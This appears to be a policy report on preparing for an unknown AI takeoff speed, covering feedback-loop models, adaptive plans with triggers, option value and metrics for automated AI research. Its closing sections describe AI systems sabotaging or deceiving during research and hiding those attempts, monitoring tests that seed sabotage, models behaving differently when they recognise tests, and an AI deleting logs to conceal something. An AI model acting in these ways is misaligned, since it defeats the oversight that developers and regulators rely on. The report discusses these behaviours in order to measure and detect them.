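# Planning for an Unknown AI Takeoff Speed: Early-Warning Indicators, If-Then Commitments and the Option to Pause

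## Why takeoff speed matters and why it is unknown

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how long that takes, and informed people have defended answers from weeks to decades. Speed matters because a government can pass a law, see how it works and amend it if it has ten years, but would mostly have to use whatever it already has if it had ten weeks. Planning for an unknown takeoff speed means preparing for either case by watching for early signs of acceleration, deciding in advance how to respond to each one, and keeping the ability to slow or stop AI development.

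"Slow" and "fast" takeoff have no agreed meaning. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoffs by duration, calling them slow if they last decades or centuries, moderate if they last months or years, and fast if they last minutes to days. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined them by economic growth, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even his slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history, since output takes more than twenty years to double at about 3% growth a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that the two definitions give different answers if the gains happen inside a laboratory before anyone deploys the results. Christiano, usually the leading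 advocate of the slow view, gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

In a discontinuous takeoff, capabilities jump well above the earlier trend, with little or no intermediate stage to observe. A continuous takeoff can also be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but steep. The essay discusses an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them, then at most one more year to significantly superhuman AI. People could observe much of that progress but would have little time to respond.

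### The feedback loop

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the idea behind a fast takeoff to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". The term now means accelerating AI progress caused by a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their successors. The loop depends on AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to develop AI systems.

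Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate how much AI could expand a company's research workforce in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that can train one can then run a huge number of copies, probably hundreds of thousands in 2025 and many millions within a few years. If each copy can do what a top researcher does, the company gains a workforce of millions. The first such systems may add far less. If they need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies are equivalent to only a few thousand experts, at least until they need less computation.

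Either way, progress speeds up at first. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guess that the extra labour could cut this to a month or two. What happens next depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

A toy model shows how progress can slow down or accelerate depending on how quickly research gets harder. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The two researchers then need three months and the four that follow need four and a half, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and the requirement keeps growing by half each time, the second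 doubling takes a month and a half and each later one takes three quarters as long as the last. The intervals add up to eight months, at which point the model gives infinite progress. That is impossible, so some physical limit has to end the process first, and nobody knows how far off that limit is.

The returns parameter, r, measures which way the contest goes. It is the number of times AI software doubles in capacity when the total research effort put into it doubles. Each new doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Since the AI workforce has also doubled, the new doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the results look like this:

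| r | Length of successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 days | Progress slows down |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 days | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 days | Progress speeds up until r falls |

Even in the row for 0.7, software capacity doubles five times in 300 days, growing about thirtyfold. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with a year of present-day progress from all sources combined, but it would start from systems that can already do all of AI research. Anyone planning a pause around that point would have to account for this growth, even if hardware did not improve.

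The research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for neighbouring fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, because the historical data leave out new capabilities and some sources of efficiency. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the data come from years in which computing power was growing fast. Their final range includes the tipping point, so it is compatible with a fizzle, though they still think an explosion is "at least decently likely".

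Scarce compute, the reason for that downward correction, is the first major limit on takeoff speed. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and the growing supply of chips may have driven past software progress more than researchers' ideas did. But better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. We don't yet know whether these workarounds are enough, but researchers could study this now by checking how far past advances depended on new hardware.

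Training time could also slow an intelligence explosion, because a frontier model can take months to train and can't help with research until it exists. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. With a thirtyfold gain, for instance, they could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left to put into a larger system. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time taken by each round of AI improvement falls rapidly towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. That would still be fast enough to overwhelm a regulator.

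Even if software improvements alone could not make AI progress accelerate, feedback loops through chip design and chip production could, though with longer delays (Forethought, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*). In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. An explosion over that period would leave time for several rounds of legislation.

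### Who expects what in late 2026

The most prominent warning of the year came on September 28, when GovAI, an AI governance research institute, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. The paper's many authors include Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI R&D within a few years, which they think could compress years of progress into months or less. They call the evidence preliminary. Some of it comes from the companies' own figures, such as Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. Such figures measure what goes into research, and Sarma and colleagues caution that more automation may be needed just to keep up the present pace.

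In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. He argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. He also sees no acceleration in the data so far. This last point is weaker than the others, because Eth and Davidson's argument is about what happens after full automation, and until then the tasks that only people can do slow everything else down. Naam admits he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

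Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to set the pace at which society changes. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If that gap lasts, it is a third brake on the loop, because choosing what to investigate is open-ended work. Their argument about institutions concerns diffusion, meaning how fast the economy takes up what AI can already do, so it doesn't rule out a takeoff inside a laboratory while hospitals and courts carry on much as before. Sarma and colleagues note that outsiders would see least in that case. Slow institutions would delay some of the harm, but they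 would also be slow to respond to it.

Some AI researchers share policy writers' belief in the feedback loop. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and report that many in the field expect AI to outdo every earlier technological revolution because of this loop. At a workshop that CSET held in July 2025, experts could not agree whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. The organisers concluded that new measurements might not resolve the disagreement, because each view rests on different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, one observer sees a rising share of automated work as the start of an explosion, while another sees it as the effect of better office software.

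### The right policy in the wrong world

In a slow takeoff, societies can regulate AI as they have regulated cars and medicines, by letting people use the technology, studying the accidents and tightening the rules. Each advance has visible effects before the next arrives, so regulators can wait for evidence of a problem and fit the remedy to it, which avoids many bad rules. In a fast takeoff, however, the first serious accident may involve a system that nobody can correct any more. Rules would also become outdated. Many proposals regulate AI by the amount of computing power used in training, and Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would quickly make such measures obsolete. Sarma and colleagues estimate that even help for displaced workers takes years of legislative and administrative work.

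A fast takeoff calls for action before there is proof of danger. GovAI's paper proposes auditors embedded in the leading companies, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, a way to shut down high-stakes experiments, and verification tools that are ready before any international agreement needs them. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies commit not to push software progress past some multiple of its recent pace, such as five times, without strong security and outside oversight. Such measures also have drawbacks if takeoff is slow. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that favour large incumbents over start-ups, obstacles to open-source development that concentrate power in a few laboratories, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that never happens and can't be counted. They add that fear of catastrophe, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of precaution.

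Government staff who understand the technology, independent testing of AI systems and good tracking of trends are worth having at any takeoff speed. Some measures also have to come early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists windows of opportunity that close early among the reasons not to leave every problem for a later superintelligence to solve. But a speed limit or a halt has large enough downsides that its timing matters, so planners need a way to postpone that decision without waiting too long.

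### The adaptive plan

Planners in other fields have faced this problem for decades under the name of deep uncertainty, where they don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works or how likely its outcomes are. In *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (2001), Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave drew on RAND's tradition of policy analysis to propose that a policy should specify how it will change. Such an adaptive plan has a first course of action that starts now and indicators, which are quantities tracked to show whether that course is still sound. It also includes triggers, the indicator levels at which the course changes, and options prepared in advance so that they are ready when a trigger is reached.

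Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed the approach for water management in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). For each measure, they ask under what conditions it will stop working and which other measures will still be available then. The answers form a map of branching routes. A dike might protect against up to half a metre of sea-level rise, whether that takes thirty years or ninety. Because when to switch measures depends on a condition rather than a date, planners can draw the whole map without knowing how fast conditions will change.

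The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, puts this into practice. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates, has protected London from storm surges since 1982, but the sea will eventually rise too high for it. The planners worked with a central case of about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 and an extreme case of 2.7 metres. Rather than build for either, they chose to start by maintaining and raising the existing defences. They also chose ten indicators to monitor, including sea level, river flow and the condition of the walls, and worked out several later options, including a new barrier downstream. Regular reviews can bring decisions forward, as the 2023 revision did when it moved the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

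RAND researchers have applied parts of this to AI. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks on its own, or AI systems doing more than half of AI research, but they do not recommend automatic responses. They observe that AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, and that policy barely changed. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarizes another RAND paper, which proposes a "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States. The strategy is to spend money now to keep options open and to prepare "break-glass" plans for a crisis.

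The Thames plan can work because the sea rises slowly. There are decades between an indicator reaching its trigger and the danger arriving (the lead time), and deciding on a new barrier and building it takes perhaps twenty years (the response time). AI may leave far less time. In Eth and Davidson's model with r at 3, all the doublings together take about 81 days, and some people expect no usable warning at all. A trigger for AI therefore has to be set much further ahead of the danger than one for a river, and much more of the response has to be ready before an indicator reaches it.

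## Deciding whether to act now or wait for evidence

An adaptive plan postpones a burdensome measure until an indicator gives planners a reason to take it. Waiting makes sense only if planners will learn something useful in the meantime, they can still act on it, and the delay itself does not do too much harm. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, at first in decisions about land.

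### Keeping a choice open

The idea of option value comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974), which considered choices such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who leaves the land alone can still build next year, but one who builds can't bring the wilderness back. If the wilderness's value is uncertain and people will learn more about it, leaving the land alone lets the owner decide later with better knowledge. A simple comparison of building with never building misses this benefit.

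Suppose a dam would earn 10 in its first few years. After that, it is equally likely to bring a further gain of 50, if the undammed valley turns out to be worth little, or a loss of 60, if the valley turns out to be worth a lot. Building now has an expected value of 10 + 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 60 = 5, which is better than never building. If the owner instead waits and builds only if the valley turns out to be worth little, they give up the first 10, but the expected value rises to 0.5 × 50 = 25.

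The OECD defines quasi-option value, often shortened to option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here it is 25, the full gain from waiting, because an owner who kept the valley and learned nothing would leave it alone and gain nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that this differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. That value is only 20 here, because an owner who expected to learn nothing would build at once and gain 5.

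Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned the idea into a rule that investors should go ahead with an irreversible project only when deferring it costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Deferring the dam costs 10 and avoids an expected loss of 30, so the owner should wait. The argument is less certain to hold when the choice is how much to build rather than whether to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that it still holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail if people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

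With AI, the irreversible step is to build or release a system that people can't later correct or withdraw. This makes the word "wait" ambiguous. When the decision is whether to develop a valley, waiting means leaving the land alone, but in AI policy, waiting for evidence usually means letting companies continue development while the evidence is gathered. The option-value argument therefore supports holding back before the irreversible step. It supports delaying regulation only while that step is still far away, and someone who doesn't know the takeoff speed doesn't know how far away it is.

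Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks there is a strong case for at least "building the brakes", which means creating the ability to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Creating that ability takes resources, but a society that has it can still develop AI quickly.

### What delay can destroy

Delay also causes irreversible losses. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence could save all of them, and if only people alive today count, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage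 point. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% would therefore need the delay to remove about three quarters of it, while someone who thinks it is 20% would need the delay to remove less than a twentieth.

A country that delays AI development can also lose its lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Carlsmith describes a developer that uses its lead to slow down and work on safety as "burning a lead". The leader can use the same lead only once, so if it pauses for a false alarm, it may have no lead left when a real one comes.

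The best time for a leader to use up its lead on a pause depends on takeoff speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses alone and has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, whether a takeoff at full speed would last 18 months or 36. In the model, the leader minimises the risk of catastrophe by pausing at the start if the takeoff would last 18 months, and by waiting almost 15 months first if it would last 36. A leader that guesses the speed wrong pauses either before the most dangerous systems exist or after much of the danger has passed.

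Precaution can also mean spending money on things that have no other use. The OECD's example of such spending is a fishing fleet. An inspection system for a danger that never appears would be another, though wasting that money would be a much smaller loss than losing a year of medical progress.

### What a warning is worth

Whether waiting is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much an observation would improve the decision. To calculate this, let p(s) be the probability of each possible state of the world s, and let C(a, s) be the cost of taking action a in that state. The planner wants the lowest expected cost, which depends on what they can find out before choosing:

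| What the planner learns before choosing | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | minimum over a of Σ p(s) × C(a, s) |
| The true state s | Σ p(s) × [minimum over a of C(a, s)] |
| An imperfect signal y | Σ p(y) × [minimum over a of Σ p(s given y) × C(a, s)] |

A planner who learns nothing has to choose one action for all states. A planner who learns the true state can choose the best action for each state, and one who sees a signal can choose an action for each reading. The value of perfect information is the cost with no information minus the cost when the true state is known, and the value of imperfect information is the cost with no information minus the cost with the signal.

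Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.3 and a slow one 0.7. Proceeding at full speed leads to disaster if takeoff is fast, a loss of 100, and to no loss if it is slow. Restraint gives up some of AI's benefits, a loss of 25 in both cases. The expected loss from proceeding is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so without further evidence restraint is slightly better, with an expected loss of 25.

A planner who knew the takeoff speed would choose restraint in the fast world and proceed in the slow one, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 0 = 7.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 25 − 7.5 = 17.5, which is the most any monitoring system could be worth.

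Real indicators make mistakes. Suppose one catches 80% of fast takeoffs in time and gives a false alarm in 10% of slow ones. Under the adaptive plan, the planner proceeds at first and switches to restraint if the indicator gives a warning:

| World and reading | Probability | Action | Cost | Share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, warning | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Restrain | 25 | 6 |
| Fast, no warning | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Proceed | 100 | 6 |
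| Slow, false alarm | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | Restrain | 25 | 1.75 |
| Slow, no warning | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | Proceed | 0 | 0 |

The expected loss is 13.75, so the indicator is worth 25 − 13.75 = 11.25, or nearly two thirds as much as perfect information. Missed takeoffs have only a 6% probability but account for 44% of the remaining loss. The calculation assumes that restraint works as well after a warning as it does from the start. The indicator is worth less if the response to a warning may fail.

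An indicator is useful only if it can change the decision. In this example, proceeding is the better choice when the probability of a fast takeoff is below 25%. A warning raises the probability from 30% to 77% (0.24 ÷ 0.31), and the absence of one lowers it to about 9% (0.06 ÷ 0.69), so the planner should choose restraint after a warning and proceed without one. A poorer indicator might catch 40% of fast takeoffs and give false alarms in 30% of slow ones. A warning would then raise the probability to 36%, and no warning would lower it to 27%. Both are above 25%, so the planner should choose restraint either way and the indicator has no value. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, an indicator has to catch more than 30% of fast takeoffs to be useful.

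### Planning for the worst case or for the average

Under the minimax rule, planners choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Restraint leads to a loss of at most 25. The adaptive plan, like proceeding, leads to a loss of 100 if a fast takeoff comes without warning. A minimax planner therefore chooses restraint now, while a planner who minimises expected loss chooses the adaptive plan.

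Minimax is easiest to defend when nobody can put even rough limits on the probabilities, the worst outcome is irreversible, and the safe option has modest, well-understood downsides. A takeoff may also happen only once, which weakens the usual argument for choosing by average outcome, that good and bad luck even out over many decisions. But minimax ignores evidence. It leads to restraint whether the probability of a fast takeoff is 30% or one in a million, and it gives no value to an indicator that could ever miss one.

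Minimax also depends heavily on which disasters the planner lists. Suppose restraint carries a small chance that a less careful rival takes the lead and causes the same catastrophe. Then restraint also has a worst case of at least 100, and minimax no longer favours it. Because such rivals exist, planners can use minimax for AI only if they have some reason to think that restraint would hold everywhere it needs to.

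Minimising expected cost takes all these possibilities into account, but it needs probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, the 0.3 is little more than a guess, so it is useful to see how the answer changes with it. If the true probability is p, the adaptive plan costs 40 on average in the fast world and 2.5 in the slow one, or 2.5 + 37.5p overall:

| Probability of a fast takeoff | Proceed | Restrain now | Adaptive plan |
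|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 25 | 3.25 |
| 10% | 10 | 25 | 6.25 |
| 30% | 30 | 25 | 13.75 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 21.25 |
| 70% | 70 | 25 | 28.75 |

The adaptive plan has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 4% and 60%, so people with very different views of takeoff speed could agree on it, including Christiano, who puts p at one in three. But the indicator's error rates are also uncertain, because nobody has observed an AI takeoff and there is no track record to show that an indicator detects 80% of them.

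Minimax regret is a compromise between the two rules. It measures how far each option falls short of the best choice in each world, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Proceeding falls short by 75 in the fast world, and restraint by 25 in the slow one. If the planner averages over the indicator's known error rates, the adaptive plan falls short by at most 15, so the rule picks it without an estimate of p. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses this rule to choose how a laboratory should divide its computing power.

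This also assumes that the catastrophe is four times as bad as restraint. If it were more than 11.5 times as bad, restraint now would be best even on average, because the 9% chance of a fast takeoff that remains after a quiet indicator would be too high to accept. Planners therefore need to decide how much risk the benefits of AI are worth.

### How much risk the benefits are worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines this question for a technology that raises economic growth but might cause human extinction. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with the parameter γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling no matter how much consumption grows.

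In Jones's simplest example, AI raises growth to 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. With γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not use the AI at either value of γ. Jones says these risk figures are made up, but they suggest that evidence that distinguishes a 1% risk from a 2% risk could be very valuable.

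A second version treats extinction as a single gamble when society adopts the AI. It gives the highest risk worth accepting:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and a halved death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because their value isn't subject to the limit on what extra consumption can add. The risk a society accepts also affects its choice between restraint and the adaptive plan. If a quiet indicator still leaves a 9% chance of disaster, a society that accepts at most a 4.9% risk would not proceed, while one that accepts 29% would. Two planners who agree about takeoff speed and the indicator could therefore choose differently because only one expects AI to extend life.

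Jones treats the risk as known, and extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Many people would reject the second assumption and accept less risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even a tiny long-run risk of extinction, especially a planner who values the future highly. Houlden (2024) extends *The A.I. Dilemma* to allow society to pause AI. In corrected code released in August 2025, a pause was the best choice for some settings.

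### How society would learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) adds learning about the risk over time. In its model, a new technology raises growth but may have harmful uses that lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes, so society should adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where the damage would be smallest. Private companies adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

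In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it could not switch back to the old technology, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

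Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly where the potential damage is large. They explain that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and that when its benefits keep growing quickly, a short delay gives up only a small part of their total value. In sectors where the potential damage is small, the result reverses, and a better technology should spread faster.

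Their model describes the adoption of a technology across the economy, and learning in it is slow. By their formula, one year without a disaster lowers the 20% chance to about 19%, and 20 years lower it to about 8%. In an 18-month takeoff, such evidence would hardly change anyone's mind. Planners would need tests and indicators that reveal much more in a month than the absence of disaster does.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if people instead discover harms mainly by using AI in the real world, faster adoption is generally better, because society finds problems sooner and can respond.

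The better assumption depends on the kind of harm. If a hospital discovers that a diagnostic system misses certain tumours, it can withdraw the system. But if a system permanently escaped human control, society couldn't correct the mistake, so it can't learn about that risk by trial and error. Gans's argument is therefore strong for most everyday harms but weak for the harms people fear most from a fast takeoff.

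Testing can provide some of the same knowledge at lower risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether developers may release a system at once or must try it in a sandbox (a restricted trial), and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. In the paper's model, this rule achieves the best possible outcome, but a tax on harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

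In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow society to learn both from using a technology and from the passage of time. In their model, a company scales up a technology that nobody can scale back down, and the company may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. The regulator can set an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can advance in each period, and revise it as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this kind of limit gives the regulator the best guarantee, whatever the company knows or wants. Their proof builds on an earlier result in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) about caps that change with the regulator's beliefs.

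This worst-case rule allows far more than a permanent halt because the regulator assumes the worst only about the company and still weighs the technology's danger by its probability. Of the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. In practice, that could remove one reason to doubt that a government would keep its word. However, the model has only one company, no foreign rival and a regulator that can enforce the cap.

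Bostrom's paper is the most favourable to speed. It compares a remaining life expectancy of 40 years today with about 1,400 years if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On these figures, launching immediately gives a longer expected life than never launching, unless the risk that it kills everyone exceeds 97%. If the technology added only 20 years of life, that threshold would be 33%. Both thresholds leave out future generations, which Bostrom sets aside for later work, and they compare launching now only with never launching.

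Bostrom also considers launching later, after more safety research, and finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years. Longer waits are unnecessary if safety improves very quickly and gain little if it barely improves. These timing models assume a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, to match the 40-year life expectancy. That is about three times the actual rate, so the models overstate how many people would die during a short delay.

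Bostrom's most useful model for an adaptive plan includes safety tests. The planner doesn't know at first how likely a newly built system is to cause catastrophe, and considers seven possible values from 1% to 99%. Each time researchers reduce the risk by a fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on safety if it keeps failing, which does better than any launch date fixed in advance. In many settings, Bostrom favors building the system quickly and then pausing before deploying it.

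This plan depends on being able to study the finished system safely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the real system exists, because researchers can examine it directly. But someone who thinks training such a system is already dangerous would want to stop earlier. Bostrom also notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

Gan's work on risk ceilings also considers when to pause. Researchers may learn more per month from a late pause, when they have more capable systems to study, but a late pause can't undo the risks people have already run. How much a month's pause improves safety depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, so a regulator has to set rules that would work even if it is fairly unproductive. In Gan's scenario, one such rule reduces the value users get from AI services over five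 years by 13%. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as the scenario's central estimate, a policy that reduced this value by 4.1% would be enough to meet the same limits on risk and delay.

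## Choosing what to measure

An indicator can change a decision only if planners expect different readings in fast and slow takeoffs. Suppose again that a fast takeoff has a probability of 30% and that restraint is the better choice above 25%. If AI would come to write most of a company's code in nine out of ten takeoffs, whether fast or slow, then seeing this happen leaves the probability at 30%. Suppose instead that the indicator is a sudden doubling in the rate at which training methods improve, which would happen early in six out of ten fast takeoffs but only one out of ten slow ones. Seeing it raises the probability to 72%, so restraint is still the better choice, while not seeing it lowers the probability to 16%, so restraint no longer is.

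Planners can measure how AI systems perform on tests, how much companies use them, or how much that use speeds up AI progress. The effect on progress matters most, but by the time it is visible there may be little time left to respond. Test results come earliest, because a system must be able to do a task before companies can rely on it for that task. However, a system that passes a test may still fail at the messier version of the task inside a company.

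Use in practice can also grow a long way without much effect on the pace. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast as people did, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast, a result known as Amdahl's law:

| Share of work AI does | Overall speed if AI is 10 times as fast as people | Overall speed if AI is instant |
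|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If AI did its share of the work instantly, automating the first half of the work would only double the speed, while going from 90% to 99% automation would multiply it by ten. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that one remaining human task, such as setting the direction of research, could hold back progress in an otherwise automated company. Automating that task could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the share of work that is automated.

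### Fourteen metrics for automated research

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics and recommend reading them together, because each has different weaknesses. They fall into four groups: experiments on AI systems, surveys of staff, records of daily operations, and data about the organisation. These seven are the most useful for a planner:

| Metric | What it records | Leads or lags automation | How it can mislead | Who could collect it |
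|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D evaluations | Scores on tasks such as repeating a published experiment or choosing between research ideas | Leads | Answers leak into training data, and good systems soon reach the top score | Companies and outside testers |
| Human-AI comparison trials | Results of people alone, AI alone, and both together on the same tasks | Leads | Results depend on how skilled the people are and which tasks the organisers choose | Companies or outside researchers, at high cost |
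| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff answers about AI's part in decisions on training runs, computing budgets and releases | Lags | Staff may play down AI's part | Companies, as part of their approval process |
| Researcher time | Shares of time that go to coding, designing experiments, instructing AI and checking its output | Lags | It misses thinking away from the screen and shifts with company priorities | Companies, perhaps with software from outside |
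| AI subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage or deceive during real research, with their severity | Lags, but may come before serious harm | AI may hide its attempts, and better detection raises the count | Companies, which could report to government |
| Compute distribution | Computing power for training, experiments, AI agents inside the company, and customers | Lags | Cheaper computation or more customers can change the shares | Companies; outsiders can make rough estimates |
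| Capital share | R&D compute costs divided by all R&D spending | Lags | It also rises with chip prices and larger training runs | Companies, from their accounts |

Evaluations are the cheapest of the experiments, and companies already publish many of them, though companies can leave out weak results. Most evaluations still test software engineering rather than choosing which ideas to pursue. Comparison trials are useful because they also test whether people still contribute anything. If a person supervising an AI gets better results than the AI alone, human oversight is still improving the work. A better joint result is not evidence about oversight if the person and the AI merely work side by side.

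Another experiment tests a company's defences. In a copy of the company's research environment, researchers tell an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws, and record how often the monitoring catches it. This doesn't show whether an AI would try such things unprompted. Evaluations of misaligned behaviour are meant to show that, but frontier models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. The last experimental metric is compute efficiency, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. Of the fourteen metrics, it comes closest to measuring the pace of progress directly, but it doesn't show whether AI researchers, better data or larger training runs caused the gain.

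Staff surveys are easy to run. In a survey Anthropic published in December 2025, employees said they used its AI system, Claude, in 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. Most also said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. Self-reports can be wrong in either direction, because people overrate a new tool at first and later take its help for granted. Questions about specific decisions are harder to answer vaguely. Each time a company approves a large training run, it could ask whether AI drafted the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change.

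Among the operational records, those showing how researchers spend their time give some of the best evidence of automation in practice. If researchers move from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI and checking its output, AI has probably taken over the coding and experiment design. Companies could also check samples of AI-written code and analyses for defects, recording whether a person had reviewed the work and how long each defect went unnoticed. For subversion incidents, the cause matters as much as the count, because an AI that deletes a log after misreading an instruction needs a different response from one that deletes it to hide something.

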